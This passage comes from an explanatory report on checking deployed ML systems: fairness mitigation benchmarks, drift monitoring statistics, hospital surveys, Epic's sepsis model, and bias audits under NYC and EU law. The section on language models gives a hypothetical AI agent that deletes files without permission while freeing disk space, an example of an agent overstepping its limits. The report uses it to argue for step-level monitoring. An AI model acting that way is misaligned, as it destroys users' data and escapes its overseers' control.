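The weight for each category is the number of people expected in it if sex and hiring were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The expected number of hired women is the number of women times the number of people hired, divided by the total, which is 40 × 48 / 100 = 19.2. There are actually 12 hired women, so each gets a weight of 19.2 / 12 = 1.6.

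| Category | Actual count | Expected count if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 36 | 60 × 48 / 100 = 28.8 | 0.80 |
| Men, rejected | 24 | 60 × 52 / 100 = 31.2 | 1.30 |
| Women, hired | 12 | 40 × 48 / 100 = 19.2 | 1.60 |
| Women, rejected | 28 | 40 × 52 / 100 = 20.8 | 0.74 |

In the weighted data, hired women count as 19.2 out of 40 and hired men as 28.8 out of 60, or 48% of each group. The company then trains its model as usual, except that the training software multiplies the model's error on each person by that person's weight. A mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as the same mistake about a hired man (1.6 against 0.8), so the trained model fits the hired women more closely than before.

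Reweighing doesn't alter anyone's qualifications or the record of who was hired. But it requires the sex of every past applicant, which a company may not have. It also doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. The model gives each new applicant a score, and the company advances those above a cut-off. Even if men and women have the same average score, more men may be above the cut-off if their scores are more spread out. The new applicants may also differ from the old ones, so anyone who uses reweighing still has to measure the results.

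### Benchmark comparisons of mitigation methods

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on mitigation methods. Controlled experiments on the people who use the tools are much rarer, as the 2026 review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues showed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 methods, counting different settings of the same algorithm separately. They used five public datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and medical care. Some datasets had two sensitive features, such as sex and race, so there were eight tasks in total. The researchers applied the methods to seven types of model on each task, which gave 938 combinations after they left out a few that the software didn't support. They ran each combination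 50 times, each time with a new random split of 70% training data and 30% test data.

Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases on average. The other 54% include changes too small to distinguish from chance, so not all of them made fairness worse. Results also varied widely by metric, with the gap in selection rates narrowing in 59% of cases and the gap in overall error rates in only 24%.

Predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures, and plain accuracy fell in 66%. In 25% of cases fairness and performance both got worse. (These percentages average over different sets of metrics, so they don't divide the cases into neat shares.)

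Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for fairness, but a method can sacrifice too much. For example, a hiring model that rejects everyone has no gap in selection rates but is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with a deliberately crude alternative that overwrites a random 10%, 20% or more of the original model's predictions with the most common answer. This shrinks the gaps by making the model worse for everybody, so a worthwhile method should lose less accuracy for the same gain in fairness.

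Reweighing did best on this test. It improved both fairness and performance in 27% of runs, and in another 50% it lost some performance but achieved a better trade-off between the two than the crude alternative. Both got worse in 12% of runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does well because it avoids adding noise by leaving the features and outcomes unchanged. The method that improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases, obscures information about group membership. It also reduced performance the most, with a large drop in 89% of cases.

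Most participants in the sessions run by Deng and colleagues tried to fix unfairness by ignoring the sensitive column. This approach is not among the 17 methods, but Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it left models about as unfair as before.

### From benchmark data to live decisions

The benchmark has no human users, so recruitment and motivation don't affect its results, but it has other limits. Each test set came from the same shuffled dataset as the training data, whereas a deployed model has to handle people who apply later. One dataset covers only 1,000 people, which leaves 300 for each test. The researchers considered one sensitive feature at a time and ran the simpler models on default settings, while a company might have to protect several groups at once and would probably tune its model.

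Most of these differences would make mitigation harder in deployed systems, though tuning may be an exception, so the 46% figure is not a forecast for those systems. The benchmark is still good evidence that applying a mitigation algorithm does not reliably make a model fairer, even on tidy public data.

A careful team could still beat the average. The 46% includes methods poorly suited to the task, and no method was best everywhere. Even the most successful one beat the others in only 30% of cases. A team that tries several methods on its own data, using a metric it chose beforehand, can discard the ones that do harm. It should then check the winner on data it didn't use to choose, because the best of 17 results is probably partly due to luck. Someone who copies one method from a tutorial and never measures the result may be using a harmful one without knowing it.

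## Monitoring products in running systems

A monitoring product compares a running model's data with a baseline and sends an alert when it detects drift, but the alert is only part of the process. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, from academic papers to vendors' websites, and divides monitoring into six stages. A team defines what to track and what counts as normal. The software observes the model, detects changes and notifies the team. Someone then investigates the cause and responds, for example by repairing the data, retraining the model, restricting its use or restoring an earlier version.

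The software does most of the logging, comparing and alerting automatically, but people still put a lot of effort into setting up the monitors and working out what went wrong. Some teams also automate retraining, which can backfire. For example, if a bank's redesigned application form collects monthly incomes but its model expects annual ones, automatic retraining will fit the model to the faulty figures, when the bank should fix the form instead.

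### The population stability index

The population stability index is a common measure of drift, especially in credit scoring. It compares how people are spread across bands of the model's score in two periods. If e is the share of people in a band during the reference period and a is the share now, the index is the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk, because the two factors then have the same sign.

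Suppose a bank sorts applicants into three risk bands and finds that fewer of them now fall into the safest one:

| Band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. By industry convention, a value below 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more means a significant change that requires action, so the bank would do nothing.

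In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) objects that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the size of index that chance alone can produce depends on the number of people and bands. Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out a better test in 2021. It multiplies the index by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of people in the two periods. If nothing has really changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. For three bands, chance produces a result above 5.99 only 5% of the time.

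With 100 applicants in each period, the bank's result is 50 × 0.063, or about 3.1, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each period it is about 31, so the mix of applicants has almost certainly changed, even though the result still counts as "little change" under the convention. The convention can also give false alarms. With ten bands and 100 applicants in each period, the test's formula implies that the index will exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time when nothing has changed. And if a band is empty in one period, the index becomes infinite, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out.

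The statistical test also has a drawback, because it detects trivial changes in large samples. With a million applicants in each period, a shift of 0.2 percentage points from the low-risk band to the high-risk band would be statistically significant. The old cut-offs are at least based on the size of the change. A sensible team would check both whether a change is real and whether it is large enough to matter.

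### Why an alert says little about decisions

Even a large, real change in the index may not mean that the model's decisions have got worse. Suppose the bank lends to the low-risk and medium-risk bands, where 2% and 6% of borrowers default. In the reference period, 3.5% of all its borrowers default. After the shift in the table, this rises to 3.7% if the default rates within each band stay the same. The bank now turns down more people because more high-risk people are applying, and the model is working as intended. If the bank had set its limit for the index at 0.05, it would still have received an alert.

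Now suppose a recession starts. The mix of applicants stays the same, so the index is zero and there is no alert. But the default rate rises to 5% in the low-risk band, 12% in the medium-risk band and 7.6% overall, more than twice the previous overall rate. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed, and comparing inputs or scores cannot detect that.

To detect it, the bank needs outcome labels, which record what happened to each person. For a loan, these may take a year or more to arrive. They never arrive for rejected applicants, because the bank doesn't find out whether those people would have repaid. Labels can also be misleading when staff act on a prediction. If a hospital model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 15 reported missing or late labels as a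 problem.

Partial labels can still help. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, found that calibration was often the first thing to fail. If a model is well calibrated, then about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk, for instance, will turn out to have the condition. The study recommends checking calibration regularly, using delayed outcomes or stand-ins for them, because a team that tracks only the number of alerts or how well the model ranks patients may miss a decline in calibration.

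### How common monitoring is

Some of the best survey data on whether organisations check the models they use comes from US hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises research by Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both. Hospitals that rely most on a vendor's model are therefore less likely to find out whether it suits their patients.

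*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, in the 2024 survey, 53.3% of hospitals with predictive models monitored most or all of them after deployment. It also reports that 65.6% had used their own data to evaluate most or all of their models for accuracy, and 52.9% had done so for bias. About a third did none of these three things for most of their models. The rise in bias checks since 2023 looks encouraging, but the two analyses may count users of predictive models differently.

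Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and one person answered for each. The bigger limitation is that the survey measured activity but not remediation. Its questions were about what share of models a hospital had checked, so a hospital that found a serious fault and withdrew the model would give the same answer as one that filed the result and kept using the model.

Surveys of practitioners in other industries are smaller. In a 2025 survey by Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, 77% of 91 respondents said they monitored systems in production. An earlier survey, *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), found that fewer than half of the models that reached production were monitored. Both figures can be true because a respondent who monitors only one model in five still counts toward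 the 77%.

In the 2025 survey, about three-quarters of the people who monitored their systems had run into problems such as falling accuracy or slow responses, compared with about half of the 20 or so who didn't monitor them. Monitoring probably reveals problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, but teams that have had problems are also more likely to start monitoring, and the survey can't separate these two effects. It does show why a low number of reported incidents is poor evidence that a system is healthy.

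### False alarms and slow repairs

Running many tests produces many false alarms. If a bank tests 50 inputs every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get an average of 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year, even if nothing in the system has changed. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for an alert as the number of tests grows, so that false alarms are expected to make up only a small share of all alerts. The correction also makes small genuine changes harder to detect.

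Practitioners complain about noisy alerts. In the 2025 survey, 40% of the challenges that respondents described concerned extra work and cost, including "alert fatigue", when people get so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. One respondent mentioned the difficulty of "dealing with noisy alerts" and of making dashboards useful without being overwhelming. Naveed and colleagues summarise two earlier interview studies, in which 18 engineers named investigating alerts as a major challenge and 13 practitioners wanted meaningful alerts that didn't overload them. This is decent evidence that people find alerts tiresome, but we can't tell from it what share of alerts they ignore, or how many of the ignored ones were real.

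Even when people respond to an alert, finding the cause can be hard. A fall in accuracy might come from the model, a broken data feed, or a change in another team's software. Better drift detection would do little to solve the two challenges that sources in the 2026 review reported most often: tracing a problem to its cause (31 sources) and gaps in skills or unclear responsibility within the organisation (30).

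About 40% of respondents to the 2025 survey said that identifying and fixing a problem took three days or more, and 12% said it took over a week. These times cover all kinds of problems, including slow servers, and respondents could only report on problems they had noticed. A bank in the recession example might lend on a bad model for a year before noticing the problem and starting a three-day repair.

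### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Outside researchers later compared its scores with what happened to patients, much as a monitoring product would if it had outcome labels.

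These comparisons usually use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A 2021 study led by Andrew Wong was one of several outside validations that found the first version performed poorly. Results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across locations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models, including this one, generally did worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

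One possible reason is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses the prescription can look accurate without giving them new information. Epic had also tested the model against outcome labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis.

Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Epic's own tests at three sites found an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the outside results were similar. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an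 Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

After each health system in this study switched over, the new version sent the alerts while the old one kept scoring the same patients without sending any. A change in the mix of patients therefore can't explain the difference between the versions, as it could in most before-and-after comparisons. The old version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site. With both set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

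The comparison may still be somewhat biased towards the new version. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and only the new version was sending alerts, which could prompt doctors to place those orders. But recorded sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

The redesign changed how a deployed system behaved, probably for the better. The new version still gives staff many false alarms, producing 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

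It is less clear that the outside validations caused the redesign. The timing fits, since the new version came out the year after the 2021 study, and so does Wong and colleagues' description of it as dealing with earlier concerns about the method. However, they cite no statement or record from Epic linking the redesign to the validations. Several of Epic's other prediction models also have a second version that hospitals can adapt to their own data, so the sepsis redesign may have been part of a general upgrade. That upgrade may itself have been a response to outside criticism, since the other models had also done worse in outside tests than in Epic's.

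### Monitoring followed by a measured change

Monitoring led more clearly to an update in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Researchers ran an AI system at two screening services, with initial thresholds set from historical data, and tracked its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests. After about two weeks, the recall rates were above target at both services, so the researchers used the new data to change the thresholds.

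| | AI recall before | AI recall after | Human first reader before | Human first reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 10% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The human readers are a rough comparison group. At service 1 their recall rate rose while the AI's fell, so a change in the women attending is unlikely to explain the AI's result. At service 2 both rates fell, by about 11% for the human readers and 19% for the AI, so a change in who came for screening could explain part of the improvement there.

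Here a finding led to a fix, and the system's output measurably changed within weeks. But a stricter threshold will nearly always reduce recalls, and the benefit to patients depends on how many cancers the system then misses, which recall rates don't measure. The study also tested monitoring under favourable conditions, because it was a feasibility study with researchers watching closely and ready to adjust the system.

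Such evidence is rare. The 2026 review covered 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The evaluations mostly measured technical matters, such as a monitor's accuracy or speed, and seldom measured the effect on the organisation or the people using the system.

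### Language models and agents

Unlike credit models, chatbots and AI agents do not produce a single score that can be sorted into bands. Products that monitor them log each request and reply, and often use another language model to rate the replies for accuracy, relevance or safety. This avoids the wait for outcome labels, but the ratings may be wrong.

An agent carries out tasks in several steps using other software. Naveed and colleagues note in their 2026 review that it can take an unsafe action on the way to a correct answer. For example, an agent might delete files without permission and then correctly report that it has freed up disk space. To catch this, a product has to record the individual steps as well as the final reply. Some products also use a language model to rate the agent's written reasoning.

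Some of these products can change a system's behaviour directly. A guardrail is a filter that blocks or alters a request or reply. Unlike a drift alert, which someone has to read, it acts automatically. This removes several steps at which a finding can get lost, but it also means that mistakes take effect immediately. Suppose one in 1,000 replies is harmful, and a guardrail blocks 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 replies, it would block 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful replies are and what users do when the system refuses a reasonable request.

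Respondents to the 2025 survey said they often monitored generative AI by hand because they couldn't find suitable tools. One explained that generic monitors don't work well for systems that answer from a company's own documents, because what counts as a good answer varies by field. Many products now exist, but the evidence for them is weak and comes mainly from the companies that sell them. In the claims collected in the 2026 review, Coralogix reports over 4,000 teams as users and Superwise reports more than 10 billion monitored model outputs, which are measures of adoption and activity. Sentry claims that over 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product, with a 10–15% rise in productivity and 20–30% faster resolution of incidents, but these figures came without a formal evaluation. Even if they are right, they measure how fast engineers work, not whether the monitored applications give users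 different answers.

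## Public records of compulsory audits

Organisations can usually keep the results of their AI checks private, but New York City makes some employers publish theirs. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* prohibits employers from screening applicants with certain software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The audits that employers have posted since then are a rare public record of the assurance companies buy when the law requires it.

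### What the law requires

Employers and employment agencies that use a hiring tool for jobs in the city are responsible for the audit, not the vendor that makes the tool. A vendor can commission an audit of its own product, but the employer must still make sure that one has taken place, according to guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, so employers choose their own.

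The law covers only software that replaces or "substantially assists" a human decision. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that ranks applicants by giving a model's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each needs an audit. Another employer using the same model wouldn't need one if it gave the score 40% and a single interview 60%.

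The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date it began using the tool, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group. It must also post the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

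The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and the department's guidance confirms that a poor result does not oblige an employer to do anything. In one of the city's own examples of a valid audit, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, although the example includes only 12 Asian women, so the ratio is very imprecise. This law would allow an employer that posted those figures to keep using the software. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

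The law makes employers obtain an audit finding but lets them decide whether to accept it and fix any problems. It therefore depends on publicity. In principle, applicants will avoid employers with bad results, and employers will demand fairer tools from vendors.

### Few employers have posted audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice that the law requires them to give applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

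The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a posted report might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have posted the report where the students didn't find it. It might also have had an audit done and illegally withheld the results. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They contacted the employers to check the findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

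The 5% is also not an estimate for the whole city, because most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers sampled from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every published audit. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors, containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software probably falls outside the law's narrow definition, so this gap doesn't measure law-breaking either. But it does suggest that the public record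 covers only a small part of the software that sorts job applicants.

The audits employers withhold may well be worse than the ones they publish. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, hiring tools on the market violate that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

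Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer, and the worse the results, the stronger the reason to withhold them. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Posting a ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

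### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Even an audit that follows all the rules may give a misleading ratio, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. The city forbids auditors to guess, so these people appear only in the count of unknowns. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 83% lacked information on sex or race for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

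Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 applicants, and 200 of them did not state their sex. The auditor can use only the first row of this table:

| Applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex known | 200 of 400 (50%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Sex unknown | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 0.73 |

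The employer posts a ratio of 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio is 0.73, below it. The employer has complied with the law and disclosed that the calculation leaves out 200 people. With different numbers, leaving them out could have made a fair tool look biased. If the 200 had advanced at the same rates as other applicants of their sex, the posted ratio would have been correct.

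Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. If s of a group's n known members advanced and the audit lists x applicants as unknown, the group's true selection rate is between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and advanced. For the women in the example, the limits are 170/600, or 28%, and 370/600, or 62%. The researchers compared each group with the most-selected group in the audit. Dividing the women's limits by the men's known rate of 50% in the same way gives an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.23.

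By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Neither number is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule, but they show that a posted ratio of 0.85 can establish little when a lot of data is missing.

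Auditors could improve these records with little extra work by also publishing the selection rate for applicants listed as unknown, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. In the example, that rate is 40% (80 out of 200), lower than the published rate for either sex. Readers would then at least know that these applicants had fared differently from the rest.

### Pooled data, test data and cut-offs

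The audit an employer posts may also reflect little of that employer's own results. Several employers can rely on one audit of pooled data if each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose an employer advances 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. The vendor pools these results with those of other customers, who advanced 450 of 900 men and 432 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 46.2% for women, so the employer posts a ratio of 0.92.

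Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found that some reports from different employers had many identical figures. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The pooling rules may well allow this, but a job applicant who reads JetBlue's report can't tell whether it describes how JetBlue treats applicants.

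If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, which is anything other than records of the tool in actual use. The city has set no standards for test data. Of the 44 reports, 75% used real data and 16% used test data, while the type was unclear in 9%. Some auditors who used test data generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will be roughly equal for every group, however the tool treats real people. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

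Audits of scoring tools are also weak because they compare how often each group scores above the median, and few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

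Despite these problems, some companies made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

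### What the ratios show, and whether they improve

In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The figure counts audits, while the earlier study's nine out of 386 counts individual ratios, so the two do not necessarily conflict. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, 37% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The remaining difference could be due to the larger and later sample. Many of the groups are also small, so some low ratios are probably due to chance.

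It is hard to tell from yearly audits whether a tool has improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without version numbers or similar information, the researchers also found it hard to tell whether a tool had changed substantially between audits. A higher ratio could also just mean that the pool included different employers. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures unless somebody had saved a copy.

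The 12 reports without a successor are also ambiguous, because the employer may have skipped its second audit, posted it somewhere obscure or stopped using the tool. Abandoning a biased tool is probably the most drastic change an audit could cause, but in the public record it looks the same as breaking the law. An employer only has to keep its results online for six months after it last uses the tool.

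One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is the clearest behaviour change in any of these studies, but it came from the duty to have an audit rather than from anything an auditor found. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, since the law doesn't require an audit of the company's human reviewers.

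### The auditors' own account

Auditors see what happens before a report appears, including when the client never posts it. Between July and December 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024, *Auditing Work*) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but thought it was not a particularly effective way to run audits. Several complained that its scope was too open to interpretation, and one said clients began by asking whether an audit was a good use of resources.

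Getting data was a major obstacle. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and doesn't have to hand them over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for an audit. The rules also give little guidance on which data to choose. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's dataset that would give excellent results.

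Some practices broke the city's rules. Auditors said that people in the industry still inferred race and sex from applicants' names, which the city prohibits. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is female. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and called it independent.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should help a client fix its system. Some offered advice on reducing bias along with the audit, while others thought this would compromise their independence. An auditor who recommends a fix and returns a year later to check it is partly assessing their own work. But if the auditor only calculates ratios, the client may not know what to do next.

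An employer that wants to act on a finding can choose a different cut-off, give the score less weight or stop using the tool. If the vendor controls the model, the employer has to persuade the vendor to change it, because the law doesn't require the vendor to act on the result.

Still, the interviews suggest that audits get clients' attention. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, saying they insisted the data must be wrong, then despaired, then accepted the result. Another said clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results showed a problem. A third thought the process encouraged ordinary staff to feel they could have a say in how their company used AI.

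This resembles the evidence on fairness toolkits and has similar weaknesses. Most of the interviewees sold audits or related services, so they had reason to think their work mattered. The study also has no before-and-after impact ratios for any client. But the interviewees' complaints about the law are more credible, because people who make money from a law have little to gain by calling it ineffective.

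### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the city's system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

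The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. One company could account for several of them, and nobody has confirmed that all 17 broke the law. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the city's reviewers were missing a lot.

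The comparison also leaves out the employers most likely to be in serious breach. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a covered tool but posted no audit would not have been on either list.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a better hotline, applicants would be unlikely to complain about an employer that ignores the whole law, because they usually learn from the employer's notice that software assessed them.

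The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review bias audits more thoroughly and to monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it cited limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations in other ways, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carried out 20% of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would presumably gain business from stricter enforcement.)

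The department has become more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). However, most of the priorities WilmerHale describes are consumer issues, such as personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The department's public page on the hiring law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains how to complain but lists no penalties or cases. It is therefore too early to say whether the tougher approach has affected employers' use of hiring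 software.

Stricter enforcement would produce more published audits, and probably better ones. It would not directly produce fairer tools, because an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law as long as it posts the number. Any improvement in fairness would have to come from other people acting on the information, such as applicants who sue or customers who switch vendors.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

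The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring companies to respond to what the auditor finds. Its audit rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), these companies must assess the systemic risks from the design or operation of their services, take measures to reduce them, and undergo an independent audit every year. The company pays for the audit.

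If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will implement them. The company can refuse a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It then publishes the audit report and its response, with confidential material removed.

Suppose an auditor finds that a video platform changes its recommendation algorithm without testing whether teenagers will see more harmful material, and recommends such tests. The platform must say publicly whether it will run them. The next year's auditor can check whether it ran them, and researchers can compare the documents from the two years. Running the tests does not in itself change what teenagers see, however. New York's audits do not provide dated records that link a finding to a response in this way.

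Researchers have begun to study the first round of these audits, which appeared in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) analyses four reports totalling about 180 pages, including audits of Facebook and Instagram by the accounting firm EY and of TikTok by KPMG. It focuses on how the auditors assessed compliance with three provisions on algorithmic systems. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) examines the role of sampling and legal analysis of content in the platforms' risk assessments and audits. Work on methods helps establish whether an auditor was likely to notice a problem, but not how many recommendations the platforms accepted, refused or carried out, which is the evidence that matters most for judging whether behaviour changed.

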